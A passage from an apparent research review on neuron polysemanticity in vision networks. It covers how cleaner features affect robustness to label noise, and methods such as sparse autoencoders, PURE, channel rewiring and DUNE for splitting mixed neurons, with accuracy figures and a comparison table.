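| None | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

A network can still learn when 90% of its training labels are wrong, because the correct class gets 10% of the labels while each of the other 99 gets about 0.9%. The cleaner features barely reduced accuracy with correct labels and improved it a lot with wrong ones. They also helped when the researchers added random noise to the test images.

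Zhang and colleagues changed the features and then measured robustness, so their experiment is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation would be. But besides making the features' meaning clearer, both methods set most features to zero, which gives the classifier fewer numbers to fit to each wrong label. Sparse features with no clear meaning might improve robustness just as much, and testing them would separate the effect of sparsity from that of clear meaning.

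They also offer a mathematical account, based on two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ that share one neuron. The task is to say which of the two is larger. A clean neuron outputs $x_1$ and a mixed neuron outputs $x_1 - x_2$. To measure how well a neuron's output $\nu$ separates the two classes, they use

$$J(\nu) = \frac{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are its mean outputs for the two classes and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations. With correct labels, the mixed neuron has the higher $J$. When at least a quarter of the labels are wrong, the clean neuron does.

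This argument is less convincing than the experiments. Halving a neuron's outputs doubles its $J$, so comparing the $J$ of two neurons means little. The sign of $x_1 - x_2$ is also the right answer to the task. Random label errors move the two class averages towards zero by equal amounts, so a classifier with enough examples would still put the boundary at zero and be right every time. The clean neuron could not do as well because it contains no information about $x_2$.

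The main experiments involve noise and unusual images, not adversarial attacks, and a network that resists one may not resist the other. On photographs with artificial fog, Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 labelled 3.7% correctly, compared with 64.5% for the standard one. Stevinson and colleagues' exploratory test found that rebuilding CLIP's activations from a sparse autoencoder's directions rarely corrected the label of an attacked image. Gorton and Lewis's results for ResNet suggest that adversarial training reduces superposition, but they don't show that reducing superposition makes a network resist attacks. These findings leave open whether clean features protect a network against attacks.

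### Whether clean neurons cost accuracy

By contrast, *Learning from Emergence* (2023) hypothesizes that large models perform well partly because a smaller share of their neurons is monosemantic. It introduces a measure of monosemanticity that requires little enough computation to use during training, and a method for inhibiting neurons that score high on it. The paper reports support for the hypothesis in language, image and physics-simulation tasks.

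These experiments used the method to fine-tune fairly small models of at most 88 million parameters. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) notes that the method has problems with effectiveness and efficiency in large networks, and adapts it to the initial training of models about 30 times larger. It also cites a finding that monosemantic neurons have less effect on performance in larger models. A neuron with little effect could be useful, useless or slightly harmful, so this finding isn't evidence that monosemantic neurons do harm.

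Dravid and colleagues found that clean neurons make up a smaller fraction of larger models, which fits part of the hypothesis. But the number of clean neurons still rises with model size, so making a model larger doesn't seem to eliminate them.

The two sides may also be measuring different kinds of performance. In an artificial task with 40 features and only 20 dimensions, Zhang and colleagues found that mixed features gave better accuracy on clean data, because they kept information about more of the features. Unmixed features did better when labels were wrong or inputs were noisy. This suggests that when a network has fewer dimensions than features, whether mixed neurons help depends on the quality of the data. It doesn't establish what happens in large networks, where inhibiting certain neurons could also help for reasons unrelated to their meaning, for instance by making the network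 depend less on any one of them.

### Splitting mixed neurons without retraining

Making neurons more consistent might reduce accuracy, so another option is to leave the network unchanged and separate the concepts its neurons respond to afterwards. Sparse autoencoders do this for a whole layer, but they reproduce its activations only approximately.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, measured how much accuracy DINOv2 lost when reconstructions from various sparse autoencoders replaced its original activations. The model labelled 84.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly with the original activations and between 77.6% and 84.3% with the reconstructions. The autoencoder that preserved the most accuracy reproduced 99.97% of the variation in the layer, but its directions were less coherent than the original neurons. Several autoencoders with more coherent directions reproduced 85 to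 90% of the variation and lost about 1.5 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. Researchers who only want to look at the directions can leave the model unchanged and lose no accuracy, but then the directions don't explain everything the layer computes.

Other methods split one neuron at a time by looking at what activates it. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each meaning of a neuron with two meanings reaches it through a different circuit, or set of neurons in earlier layers. For each of the images that activate the neuron most, the method calculates how much each lower neuron contributed, then groups images with similar contributions. It separated the two meanings of a neuron that fired for both shaggy dogs and mazes. The method does not change the network, but the resulting neurons are only "virtual". Researchers can tell which meaning is active in an image, but they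 can't easily switch one meaning off or apply feature visualization to it.

### Rewiring a neuron

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) build the separate neurons into the network. Their example is channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, which fires for digital clocks and cauliflowers. For each class, they average the previous layer's contributions to the channel, then compare the two averages. They treat a cosine similarity below 0.5 as evidence of two concepts, and the similarity for clocks and cauliflowers was 0.47.

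The next step is to sort the channel's incoming connections into those that matter mainly for clocks, those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the rest. Let $K$, $C$ and $R$ be what these three groups contribute to the channel for a given image. Three new channels replace the old one:

- a clock channel, which receives $K + R$
- a cauliflower channel, which receives $C + R$
- a residual channel, which receives only $R$

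Both of the first two channels include $R$, so the network adds them and subtracts the residual:

$$(K + R) + (C + R) - R = K + C + R$$

The result is the original activation, so the network's output doesn't change. Hesse and colleagues applied this method to every channel in the layer that met their definition of polysemantic. For images of the first concept, the first new channel had on average 114% of the original activation and the second −9%. For images of the second concept, the figures were −21% and 125%. The residual was close to zero, so the two channels accounted for almost all of the response to these classes.

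The method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time. It also can't detect a mixture made in an earlier layer. If a neuron in the previous layer fires for both clocks and cauliflowers and passes its activation on, the contributions look the same for both classes, and the method treats them as one concept. PURE has a similar limitation if it uses only the previous layer.

Bağcı and colleagues split neurons into subunits without using labels. For the inputs that most activate a neuron, their method multiplies each activation in the previous layer by its connection weight to get its exact contribution. It then groups inputs with similar contributions, creates a subunit for each group, and divides the neuron's weights among the subunits so that they add up to the original neuron. DINOv2's accuracy therefore stayed at 84.3%. The average coherence of a unit's top images rose from 36.2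 for the original neurons to 64.9 for the subunits, higher than for any sparse autoencoder they tested. That score depends on image similarity as measured by DINOv2 itself, but the subunits also did best on a test of how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over all images.

Exact splitting also has drawbacks. Different neurons can produce subunits for the same concept, and the subunits are active for most images, often with negative values that are hard to interpret. The method also has to be run on every neuron, or on those chosen using a screening score such as Gupta and Kumar's index. The table compares exact splitting with the alternatives.

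| Approach | Cost | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 17 to 26 points of ImageNet accuracy in Chen and colleagues' networks | How simple detectors combine into a label, and the original network |
| Sparse autoencoder | A second network to train, and some accuracy if its output replaces the layer | The part of the activations it fails to reproduce |
| PURE | A separate analysis for each neuron | Weaker activations, and what happens if one meaning is removed |
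| Hesse and colleagues' rewiring | Class labels, and one pair of concepts at a time | Mixtures made in earlier layers |
| DUNE | Up to eight times as many units in the layer | Duplicate concepts and negative activations |

Splitting a neuron into subunits that together reproduce it exactly can't make its name more stable under attack. The network computes the same function, so every adversarial image that fooled it before still does. If an altered image of a teapot raises the input to the bird-head neuron by 3, the changes in its subunits' inputs must also add up to 3. But splitting could help explain the error. If the rise is in a subunit for something other than bird heads, the attack has exploited a second meaning that the neuron's name left out. If the rise is in the bird-head subunit, that subunit is as unstable as the original neuron.
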